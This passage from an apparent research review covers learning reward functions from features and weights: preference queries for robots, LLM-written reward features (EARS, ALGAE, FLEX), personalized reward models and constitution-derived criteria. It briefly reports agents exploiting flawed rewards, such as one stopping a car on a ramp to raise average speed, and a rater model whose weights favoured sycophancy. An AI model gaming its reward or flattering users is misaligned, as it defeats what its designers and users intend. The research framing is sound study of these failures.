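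Explanations therefore helped more clearly than in the simulations, possibly because the simulated raters already considered every feature equally even without an explanation. Real people probably don't, so an explanation can make their answers more informative. The study also stopped after ten comparisons, so it doesn't show whether performance would later decline.

Participants found the comparisons easier to answer with explanations (p = 0.002) and better understood the purpose of the comparisons (p = 0.026). Their reported workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But explanations did not significantly improve participants' ratings of how well the questions covered what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113), and participants didn't significantly prefer having them (p = 0.231). One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others,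 the same problem of balance that appeared in the simulations.

Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with those who gave new demonstrations in the earlier study. Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), as expected, since people clicked a button instead of moving an arm. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

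In the study with people, a simulated person had given the faulty demonstrations, and the researchers told the software which feature that person had neglected. The study therefore tested how well the robot can use a correct diagnosis, but not whether it can make one from a real person's teaching.

If the software classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards good information. This happened in some of the simulations, for example with the height above the table, and the robot performed worse at first, until new answers replaced the lost information. The opposite mistake may last longer. If the software classes a neglected feature as well taught, the robot keeps its misleading belief and has little reason to ask about the feature, because the belief seems certain.

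A feature wrongly classed as irrelevant has the same problem, since the robot becomes confident that its weight is near zero. This is most likely to affect people with unusual preferences, because the language model judges what a typical person would care about and is instructed to class a feature as irrelevant when in doubt.

Participants in both studies also knew from the start that all four goals mattered, including distance from the laptop and from people. So neither study included anyone who was indifferent to the feature in question, although the purpose of asking is to tell indifference from neglect. Naming a feature might suggest to an indifferent person that they should care about it.

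The method also assumes that the list of candidate features is complete. Suppose the person steers the cup around a candle that the robot doesn't measure, and the distance to the laptop varies as a result. The robot may infer that the person neglected the laptop and ask about the laptop instead of the candle.

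## Features written by a language model

In the studies by Merker and colleagues, a language model sorts features that a designer has already listed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have language models write the list as well. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), turns a short task description into a reward function without running the task. It is meant for problems such as drug dosing, where producing bad episodes to show a rater would be costly or dangerous.

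### From a task description to code

Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro hold a scripted conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. Both receive a brief task description and the Python code that defines what the agent can observe. They list objectives people might have, drop those the observations can't measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest. The number of features is not fixed in advance. Each function computes one feature's value at each step, and φ(τ) sums each feature over the episode. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the restrictions.

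Some evidence supports having the language model write only the features, not the weights. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a test in which a language model wrote a complete reward for a simulated walking robot. The model chose the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded the robot for not walking.

### Questions about invented episodes

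The models also output a guessed range for each feature's total over an episode. The software then generates a synthetic episode by drawing each total at random from its range. The result is a list of d numbers without a trajectory. In principle, the learner doesn't need a trajectory, because it uses only the difference in features, ψ.

The two episodes in a pair differ in at most two features. For the delivery robot, a question might be whether five extra minutes are worth one fewer close pass, with everything else equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect such questions to be easier but haven't tested this. Health surveys support this expectation. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, more people considered every attribute when some attributes were the same in both options, and *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* notes that such overlap also reduces dropout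 and makes choices more consistent.

Invented episodes also separate features that always change together in real episodes, such as minutes and close passes on the robot's usual route, because two invented episodes can differ only in minutes.

However, a badly guessed range can waste most of the questions. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 at each step, EARS allows its total to be anything from 0 to the number of steps. If the models used this range for the share of people critically ill in a 192-step pandemic, the average invented episode would have half the population critically ill throughout. In one of the pandemic objectives described below, having 1% critically ill throughout is as bad as having the strictest restrictions throughout. In 98% of random pairs, the difference in illness would therefore outweigh any possible difference in restrictions, and the answer would give almost no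 information about how much restrictions matter. EARS therefore has to choose its pairs carefully.

### Two ways to fit the weights

If the answers are noisy, EARS fits the weights by ordinary logistic regression. To choose the next pair, it trains ten small neural networks on the answers so far and picks the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. If five networks predict 0.9 and five predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all ten predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so unlike volume removal, this rule assigns no value to comparing two identical episodes.

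If the answers are infallible, EARS solves a linear program, a problem made up of linear equations and inequalities. With ψᵢ as the features of the preferred episode minus those of the other, it looks for any weights that satisfy

w·ψᵢ ≥ ε for every answer i, with each weight between −1 and 1,

where ε is 0.0001. When the rater calls two episodes equally good, the condition is w·ψᵢ = 0. Usually a whole region of weights satisfies the conditions, and the solver returns one point in it.

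To choose a pair, the software finds the smallest value ℓ and the largest value u of w·ψ within that region for each candidate. If ℓ and u have the same sign, all the remaining weights give the same answer, and the pair scores 0. Otherwise, the pair scores u − ℓ. EARS then queries the pair with the highest score.

If the two answers from the first robot example are infallible, the remaining weights all penalize delay, and they penalize a close pass more than a minute and a half of delay. The table shows four possible next questions, in which run A takes longer than run B but has fewer close passes.

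| A's extra minutes | Close passes A avoids | Range of w·ψ | Score | Share of remaining weights that prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | −4 to 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | −12.3 to 1 | 13.3 | 7.5% |

A rater who never made mistakes would give the same answer to the two middle questions, since both ask about three minutes per pass, but one scores four times as high as the other. The last question scores highest even though 92.5% of the remaining weights imply the same answer to it. The rule favours questions with large differences over questions that divide the remaining weights evenly.

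Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also invent episodes, but they construct each pair so that the answer cuts the region roughly in half. If all answers are correct, they need on the order of n·log(n/δ) answers for n features and an error of δ. A person chooses the features through a guided procedure, starting from objectives such as avoiding traffic and repeatedly considering why each one matters until they reach something like saving time.

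Treating answers as infallible makes mistakes hard to notice. In a contested pair, some remaining weights favor each option, so either answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and a wrong answer permanently removes the true weights. A contradiction can appear in EARS only after it runs out of contested pairs and starts asking about others, when there may be no weights that satisfy all the answers. If a rater errs 5% of the time, the chance that 50 answers are all correct is 8%.

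### Three simulated tasks

The tests use three simulators from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In the pandemic task, the agent raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of restrictions. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes for 20 days. In the traffic task, it controls autonomous cars on a highway. Each task has two target rewards, and the aim is to recover each of them:

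- **Pandemic:** both targets penalise critical illness, strict restrictions and frequent changes. One adds a political cost for tightening restrictions when few people are infected.
- **Glucose:** one target minimises health risk and insulin use, and the other minimises the expected cost of treatment. Both impose a huge penalty if the patient dies.
- **Traffic:** one target combines speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, and the other is simply the average speed of all vehicles.

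The measure of success is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares how the learned and target rewards rank the same episodes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, and X and Y count pairs that are tied under only one of them. The result runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, 0.85 means that the learned reward orders 92.5% of pairs correctly, and 0.27 means 63.5%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute it on 500 real episodes, which they collected while training an agent on the target reward.

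The paper compares EARS with asking Gemini to write the whole reward function. Both methods receive the same description of the objective. In EARS, Gemini uses it to answer each comparison three times, and the majority answer is kept. The realistic version of the description imitates what a careful stakeholder might write. The detailed version comes from a language model that has seen the target's code, and it includes how the target trades one quantity against another.

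| Target | Realistic description: direct | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: direct | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, treatment cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The only large difference is for health risk. Each figure is an average of three runs. With the realistic description, the gap is 0.58 and the standard errors are 0.29 for direct prompting and 0.10 for EARS, so the gap is less than two standard errors. The detailed description gives stronger evidence, because the gap is 0.63 and the standard errors are 0.17 and below 0.01. Direct prompting does well on average speed, which involves no trade-off.

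EARS did poorly on the other two targets. Even with the detailed description, it scored 0.32 on the pandemic target with political cost and 0.20 on the traffic target with several goals. With the realistic description, it did worse than direct prompting on that traffic target.

In the pandemic case, EARS reached 0.73 with 2,000 answers from a simulated rater based on the target reward, but 0.32 on the same target with Gemini's answers. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from Gemini's answers, and the features were probably not the main problem.

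### How the simulated rater worked

The target rewards can score only real steps, and an invented episode has none, so the researchers fitted another function to score episodes from their feature totals and used it to answer the comparisons. They chose the function that best reproduced the target's ranking of the 500 test episodes.

Information about the test episodes thus leaked into the answers, so the simulated-rater results probably look better than they should. The results in the table above don't have this problem, because Gemini answered from a description. But in both cases the rater sees only the features the language models wrote, so it can't penalize anything the models left out.

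### Invented episodes against real ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared EARS with two methods that learn from real episodes, both of which use a neural network on the simulator's raw observations. They report that EARS needed far fewer answers than the method that feeds in every step separately, which for glucose means about 553,000 numbers per episode. EARS usually matched or beat the other method, which adds up each observation over the episode.

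This doesn't show that invented episodes are as informative as real ones. EARS also had better features, a simpler model and carefully chosen pairs, while the other methods got random pairs. A fairer test would fit linear weights to the same features using real episodes. The features seem to account for much of EARS's performance. When EARS invented episodes from raw observations instead, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 for treatment cost.

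### What a high score can hide

Suppose a learned reward puts 499 of the 500 test episodes in the correct order but ranks the worst one first. It still scores 0.992, yet an agent that maximises this reward will aim for the worst episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards and found that the agents could behave badly even when the flawed reward had a strong positive correlation with the true one. When they rewarded average speed in a merging task, larger networks learned to stop the autonomous car on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway drive faster but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Average speed is also one of the targets for EARS, so EARS would reproduce this fault if it matched that target perfectly.

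### Could people answer these questions?

EARS used a simulated rater instead of human raters. It used 1,000 answers when the rater made no errors and 2,000 when the answers were noisy. At ten seconds each, 2,000 answers would take a person more than five hours.

People can compare invented options, at least when they make only a few comparisons. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, patients chose between hypothetical treatments with several attributes held equal. These choices are much like the questions in EARS, but each patient made only 12 of them, plus one more as an attention check.

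Those treatments were also at least conceivable, whereas EARS draws its feature totals independently, so it could describe a pandemic with no restrictions at any point and fifty changes in the level of restrictions. A person might reject the question, or imagine a different episode that makes sense and judge that instead. The researchers leave open whether people can reason about such episodes. Better instructions might help a little. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the question can bring people's answers closer to the assumed model, though the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

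### What the code can't express

A language model can write a sensible feature that is too crude. Suppose the feature counts glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the health-risk target, risk is lowest near 139, and the penalty is about 20 at 75 and 3.5 at 180. The feature treats all three readings the same, so no weight on it can reproduce their different penalties. Neither description given to the models includes the reading where risk is lowest.

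Another example is the political cost, which applies only when the agent tightens restrictions while infections are low. If the features record total infections and total changes separately, no weights can represent that combination, just as separate door features couldn't represent "leave by the door you entered". The models would have to write a feature for the combination.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids this limit in the same simulators. It starts with a designer's reward and trains a neural network to correct that reward at individual steps. But the method needs real episodes, including some from an agent that exploits the faulty reward.

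### Features from demonstrations and spoken corrections

Earlier work gave the language model an example of good behaviour. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method in which a person demonstrates the task and the robot plans its own path with its current features. GPT-4o compares the two paths, names the missing feature that best explains the difference, and writes code for it. The robot then refits its weights to the demonstrations, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the person's.

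In one simulated task, a robot arm had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop. When the goal moved, ALGAE's paths scored 0.90 on a scale from the worst path to the best, against 0.63 when the language model wrote the features and weights without a demonstration. When the task was to keep away from a person, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.66 and 0.67. Without demonstrations, the model tended to list many irrelevant features. In the simulation, ALGAE stopped based on a comparison of paths on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide when to stop instead.

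ALGAE can only add features, so a mistaken feature stays in the list. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also broaden or remove them. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Demonstrations still determine the weights. In a grid task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE scored 0.69. A single prompt asking for a complete new list scored 0.78, so splitting the job into steps helped.

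Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm over sequences of five changing scenes. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for performing the task (p = 0.035). The researchers had told them which preferences to teach, all of them common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX works less well for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The broadened feature would serve someone badly if they wanted the coffee away from their laptop but near their phone, because a single weight covers both devices.

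## Shared features and personal weights for language-model answers

Features that a language model writes from common sense tend to miss whatever is unusual about a particular person. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) instead learn features from people's disagreements. They train a network on comparisons by many raters, freeze the learned features, and then fit separate weights for each new person.

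An episode here is a complete answer to a prompt, and the rater picks the better of two answers. Developers of language models usually pool everyone's choices and fit a single scoring function. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, a model that always gives A leaves 49% of its users with the answer they like less. If the model had information about each user's taste, it could give both groups the answer they prefer.

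### Learning features from disagreement

The score that rater h gives to answer y to prompt x is w_h·φ_θ(x, y). The network's parameters θ are the same for everyone, while the d weights in w_h belong to one person. Training adjusts θ and all the raters' weights together to minimise

L = −Σ log σ(w_h·(φ_θ(x, y⁺) − φ_θ(x, y⁻))).

The sum runs over all comparisons, h is the rater who made each one, and y⁺ is the answer they preferred to y⁻. The only extra data this needs is an anonymous ID for each rater. (The loss printed in the paper leaves out σ, so it would take the logarithm of a negative number whenever the model predicted the wrong choice.)

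For a new person, the learner keeps θ fixed and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone. This is the logistic regression from the first section, with a known φ and a convex loss. The joint problem isn't convex, but the developer needs to solve it only once and has plenty of data.

Distinguishing between raters matters because opposite preferences cancel out when their data are pooled. Suppose half the raters like long answers and the other half like short ones just as strongly. In the pooled data, length makes no difference to an answer's chance of winning, so measuring it would not improve the network's predictions. With personal weights, a single length feature explains both groups' preferences, with a weight of +2 for one group and −2 for the other.

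### Why more answers can't replace more raters

Suppose m raters each make n comparisons. Barreto and colleagues prove that, for any fixed model, the average loss on these data differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

(1/3m)·[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. They rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. V₁ measures how much the loss varies between one rater's answers, and V₂ how much the average loss varies between raters. More answers per rater shrink only V₁/n. The table uses V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

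| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

Even unlimited answers from 60 people show only what those 60 people prefer. The bound is about eight times smaller when the same 6,000 comparisons come from 6,000 people instead of 60.

Taken literally, the formula recommends one comparison per rater, which would be useless for training this model because a rater's own weights can explain a single choice under almost any features, so the features wouldn't have to capture anything. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by treating the fitting of the weights as part of the model, so each rater must supply some extra answers for that fitting. The formula also assumes the model was fixed before anyone saw the data. Their version for a trained model adds a term for how many different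 models the training could produce, but their general estimate of that term is far too large to be useful for language.

If the number of features, d, is too small, the model gives the same scores to people with different tastes. If it is too large, such as 60 features for 60 raters, the network could in principle make each feature one rater's private score, and those features would help little with a new rater. In the experiments, 32 features were enough to keep accuracy nearly constant as the raters' tastes became more varied. A model with 128 features also adapted well, so the risk of private features seems to have been small there, perhaps because all the features came from one shared network.

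### Thirteen criteria and 8,192 possible users

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with pairs of answers, and Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 formulas that measure properties of an answer, including its length, its share of vowels, its share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic user likes or dislikes each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users, and always picks the answer with the higher total. The network was not given the 13 measurements and had to learn its own features from the users' choices.

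Training used 60 raters, and testing used 500 other users. In the standard setting, each user had a 70% chance of liking each criterion.

| Method | Comparisons from the new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 0 | 62.6% |
| Same network, final weights refitted | 10 | 62.9% |
| 32 shared features, personal weights | 5 | 58.9% |
| 32 shared features, personal weights | 10 | 70.5% |
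| 32 shared features, personal weights | 30 | 76.6% |
| 32 shared features, personal weights | 90 | 79.0% |

An accuracy of 70% from ten comparisons is quite good, because identifying one of these users exactly takes about 11.5 bits on average and ten comparisons give at most ten bits. With five comparisons, however, personal weights did worse than one score for everyone, so a new user would at first be better off with the shared score. Accuracy also rose surprisingly sharply between five and ten comparisons, after gaining only 1.4 percentage points between three and five, and Barreto and colleagues don't explain why.

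The second row matters most for the choice of feature map. It refits the last layer of a network trained on choices pooled across raters, which did no better than leaving the network unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling raters apart can't capture the differences between them. This is plausible, but the comparison also changed the number of weights. With the pooled network, ten answers had to determine 1,024 weights instead of 32. Reducing the pooled features to 32 first would have been a fairer test.

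The training data were also far more plentiful and accurate than real data. Each of the 60 raters answered about 3,200 comparisons, judging by the paper's training steps and batch size, and never made a mistake.

### Other comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also put ten of a user's choices into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked them to predict the next choice. Both did about as well as chance. The models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The user's criteria were also odd ones for a language model to infer. When the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, both models were right 62–64% of the time, and Gemini did no better with the examples than without them.

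Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses a user's earlier choices into a short vector and feeds it to the reward model. Its published accuracy on UltraFeedback is 61.5%. Shared features with personal weights reached 61.6%, effectively a tie, when Barreto and colleagues matched the original protocol as closely as they could. The test had only four simulated raters, each of whom cared about a single attribute. All four also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well either method works for a new person.

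To approximate real taste more closely, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on all but one rater, then used 50 comparisons from the remaining rater to predict its choices. Personal weights matched or beat both the single score and the refitted one in most cases. However, each reward model represents a group's average taste, and they kept only the examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority.

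Personal weights can also change which answers a user gets. In another test, the researchers generated 40 answers to each prompt and had each method pick the best. The synthetic users preferred the answers picked with personal weights, and this advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) avoids generating so many answers. It starts with several known reward functions and a model fine-tuned for each, estimates a user's weights from comparisons, and blends the models in proportion to those weights.

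### Tests on real people

A personalised model can look accurate without learning anything about the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on preferences derived from individual users' stated needs. Models given no information about the user still get 70–75% right, because many personal needs match what makes an answer good for anyone. The better test is whether personal weights predict a user's preferences more accurately than shared weights do.

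In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two datasets of choices by real people, PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, their model predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the reward model it started from. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't help even for people with more than 200 comparisons, and they reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for newcomers with five.

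The method can find personal tastes in principle. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set of weights.

This still doesn't show that people mostly want the same things. Eldagla and colleagues turned answers into numbers with a network taken from a reward model, and they used the network without retraining it. The reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone, much like the pooled network whose features failed in the earlier experiment. The planted preferences were directions in the network's output, so the method could find them. The method would have missed a real difference in taste that the network doesn't represent. The community datasets also have far fewer answers per person than the 3,200 in the synthetic experiment. The median was 225 on Community Alignment,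 and PRISM had about a tenth as many.

The study also corrects an earlier result from LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues that has the same shared features but allows only non-negative weights that sum to 1. LoRe's published code wrote the preferred answers as plain text and the rejected ones as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published figures.

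### Features with names

Learned features are hard to interpret, partly because they can be mixed together, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing any score. Many researchers therefore start with named criteria. In compositional preference models (Go et al., 2023), a language model scores each answer on a short list of attributes such as helpfulness, and logistic regression fits the weights to people's choices. ArmoRM (2024) also predicts scores for named attributes, but a second, small network sets the weights according to the prompt. Accuracy can then count for more in a medical answer than in a poem, whereas a model with a single w would need extra features to make that distinction.

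Good attribute scores are scarcer than plain preferences, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train two sets of weights on the same learned features. One predicts which answer people prefer, and the other predicts scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They used the resulting reward model to improve a small language model on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Joint training raised both the reward and the score from a stronger reference model, whereas with earlier reward models the reference score could fall while the reward kept rising. The preference score alone worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores, which suggests that the attributes helped mainly by improving the shared features. They offer a theorem to explain this, but it guarantees nothing if the constant linking the two scores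 is zero, which the theorem allows.

The longest list of named criteria comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open models each scored answers on these criteria and also ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. They then fitted linear weights to reproduce each model's rankings, so the weights describe an AI rater's preferences.

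For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to spot in a network with unnamed features, but here the researchers could see it and replace the positive weight with a penalty. They used the new weights to select training answers, and the retrained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it. The same approach let them trade helpfulness against caution without collecting new preferences.

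Some of these criteria only loosely fit the definition of a feature map. To score sycophancy, the grader compares an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The feature therefore depends on both the episode and what else the model would have written.

Leaving information out of the feature map can even be useful. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for a job-recommendation task. Ordinary neural reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, but the weighted criteria mostly did not. The relevant criterion measures whether the model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so no weight on it can reward a stereotype. The bias could still enter through other criteria that correlate with it.

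Many systems that use weighted criteria never fit the weights to anyone's judgements. *Focal Reward* (2026) gets its starting weights from GPT-4o, and *MyPCBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, uses hand-written weights. Such weights reflect an opinion about what should matter, which may differ from what determines people's choices.

### Which criterion decided the choice?

Suppose answer A scores 4 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, while B scores 2 and 3. Any pair of positive weights gives A the higher total, so if a rater prefers A, we can't tell whether accuracy or warmth decided the choice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces this problem when it trains a model to write weighted criteria for emotional-support conversations. Rewarding the model for criteria that favour the preferred answer doesn't ensure that the weights are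 right, so the paper adds a second reward for ranking the weights in line with the kinds of support that the preferred answer contains.

The problem is worse with thousands of unnamed features, because each choice changes the weights on all the features that differ. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes. Under the standard model, Brown's earlier place in the alphabet explains the choice equally well if the features include both differences. For written answers, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a model may learn to favour length or politeness in the same way.

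There is some direct evidence that a reward model can choose the right answer for a wrong reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study reward models that critique two answers before choosing one, and compare these critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. They summarise that 20–30% of correct choices rested on flawed critiques, but the share was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one smaller model. In one example, the model preferred the right answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers factually correct, whereas the human critic had rejected the other answer for its errors.

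In mathematics problems, the same models rarely reached the right result through bad reasoning. A model choosing between only two verdicts can often be right by luck. Rewarding critiques that matched the human ones, as well as correct choices, improved the predictions of both models the researchers tried it on. Their measure may overstate how often models are right through bad reasoning, because it treats a critique as flawed if it doesn't match the human's main points, and an answer can be better for more than one reason. The study also concerns the reasons models give and doesn't measure how often a learner misreads a person's choice.

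Wojtowicz and colleagues make the reasons easier to identify by reducing the number of candidates. A language model lists reasons for choosing between many pairs of options, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It also labels which option in a pair is higher on each dimension. The method uses these labels to find a direction for each dimension in a 4,096-number embedding, and fits a person's weights on those directions alone.

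In a test of this approach, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. The named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Unnamed directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible did about as well as the named dimensions for films and slightly worse for dilemmas.

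Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice, such as a love of action films, and could confirm or remove it. This improved accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, even though film viewers clearly preferred the resulting description of their taste. People's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

Nobody has tested the method on people's choices between language-model answers. For these answers, 15 dimensions such as conciseness, structure and clarity captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. This doesn't necessarily rule out the method, since much of the variation between answers may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences.

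A direction also may not measure the concept it is named after. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of the same six concepts, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's examples. The two directions for "formatting" nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.93, but the two for "repetition" were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25.

### Scoring a whole agent run

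The same method works for longer episodes, such as an agent's attempt to help an airline customer. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria for such runs and fitted their weights by regression. They used 200 complete runs on 25 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. In place of human ratings, they used the benchmark's automatic check of whether the agent had succeeded. The regression kept five criteria, and the software then dropped two because their weights were negative.

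The researchers used the remaining weighted sum to improve the agent automatically. The agent's success rate on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they used the benchmark's check as the reward. The difference between 72% and 68% is one task, so the learned score was about as useful as the benchmark's check.

Ryan and colleagues fit the weights by partial least squares with a single component, which makes each weight proportional to how strongly its criterion varies with the label, whatever the other criteria measure. If two criteria both measured politeness, each would get its full weight and politeness would count twice, so the weights can't be read as exchange rates between criteria. Logistic regression would tend to split the weight between the two politeness criteria, but it is less stable with few labels.

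Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, use named criteria for coding agents without adding them up. They label about 150,000 pieces of real work with 24 behaviours, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. Only 4% of these pieces have a record of how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. They train one network to predict both the behaviours and success, so it also learns from the pieces without that record. On the tasks in a standard coding benchmark where the choice could matter, picking the best of eight attempts by the network's score solved 15.9 percentage points more tasks than picking at random. Networks trained only on benchmark runs predicted success in real work no better than chance.
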